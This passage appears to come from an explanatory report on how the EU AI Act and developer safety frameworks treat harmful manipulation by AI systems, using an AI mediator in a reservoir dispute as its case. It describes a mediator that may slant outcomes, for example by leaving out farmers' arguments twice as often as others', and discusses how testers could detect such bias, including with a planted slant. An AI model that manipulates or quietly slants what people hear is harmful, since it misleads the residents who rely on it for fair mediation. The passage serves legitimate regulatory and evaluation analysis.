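The third condition doesn't require intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text covers systems whose distorting effect nobody intended, and harm to groups as well as individuals. But the Act's *Recital 29* says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

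The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems whose provider also provides the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms. National authorities deal with most others, which would include a reservoir mediator that a small firm built on someone else's model.

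Checks on transcripts and summaries provide evidence about the second condition, and measured shifts provide evidence about the third. Ethical constraints mostly prevent experiments from testing the fourth.

The Act separately requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. EUbusiness lists harmful manipulation among these risks, along with cyber offence and loss of control. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since the same date in August. Akbulut and colleagues say that the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Article 5 does. They argue that testing before release also has to cover the process, because a model's behaviour is what a tester can reliably observe at that stage.

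Small slants probably fall outside these rules. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biases like those they found are legal in the EU and unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The EU AI Act treats systems intended to influence a vote as high-risk, but a mediator that tilts a referendum by accident has no such intended purpose.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, several developers mention manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish with their models, but standards for testing it are still at an early stage. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A mediator could stay far below that threshold and still leave out twice as many of the farmers' arguments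 as of anyone else's.

A developer who wants to claim more than legal compliance therefore has to state the claim precisely. For the reservoir, a defensible claim might be that the mediator, with this model and these instructions, moved residents less than 2 points further than balanced evidence did in 40 water disputes in one country, and that the same checks detected a planted slant of 20 percentage points. This is much narrower than "our mediator does not manipulate", but another tester could check whether it is true by repeating the work.
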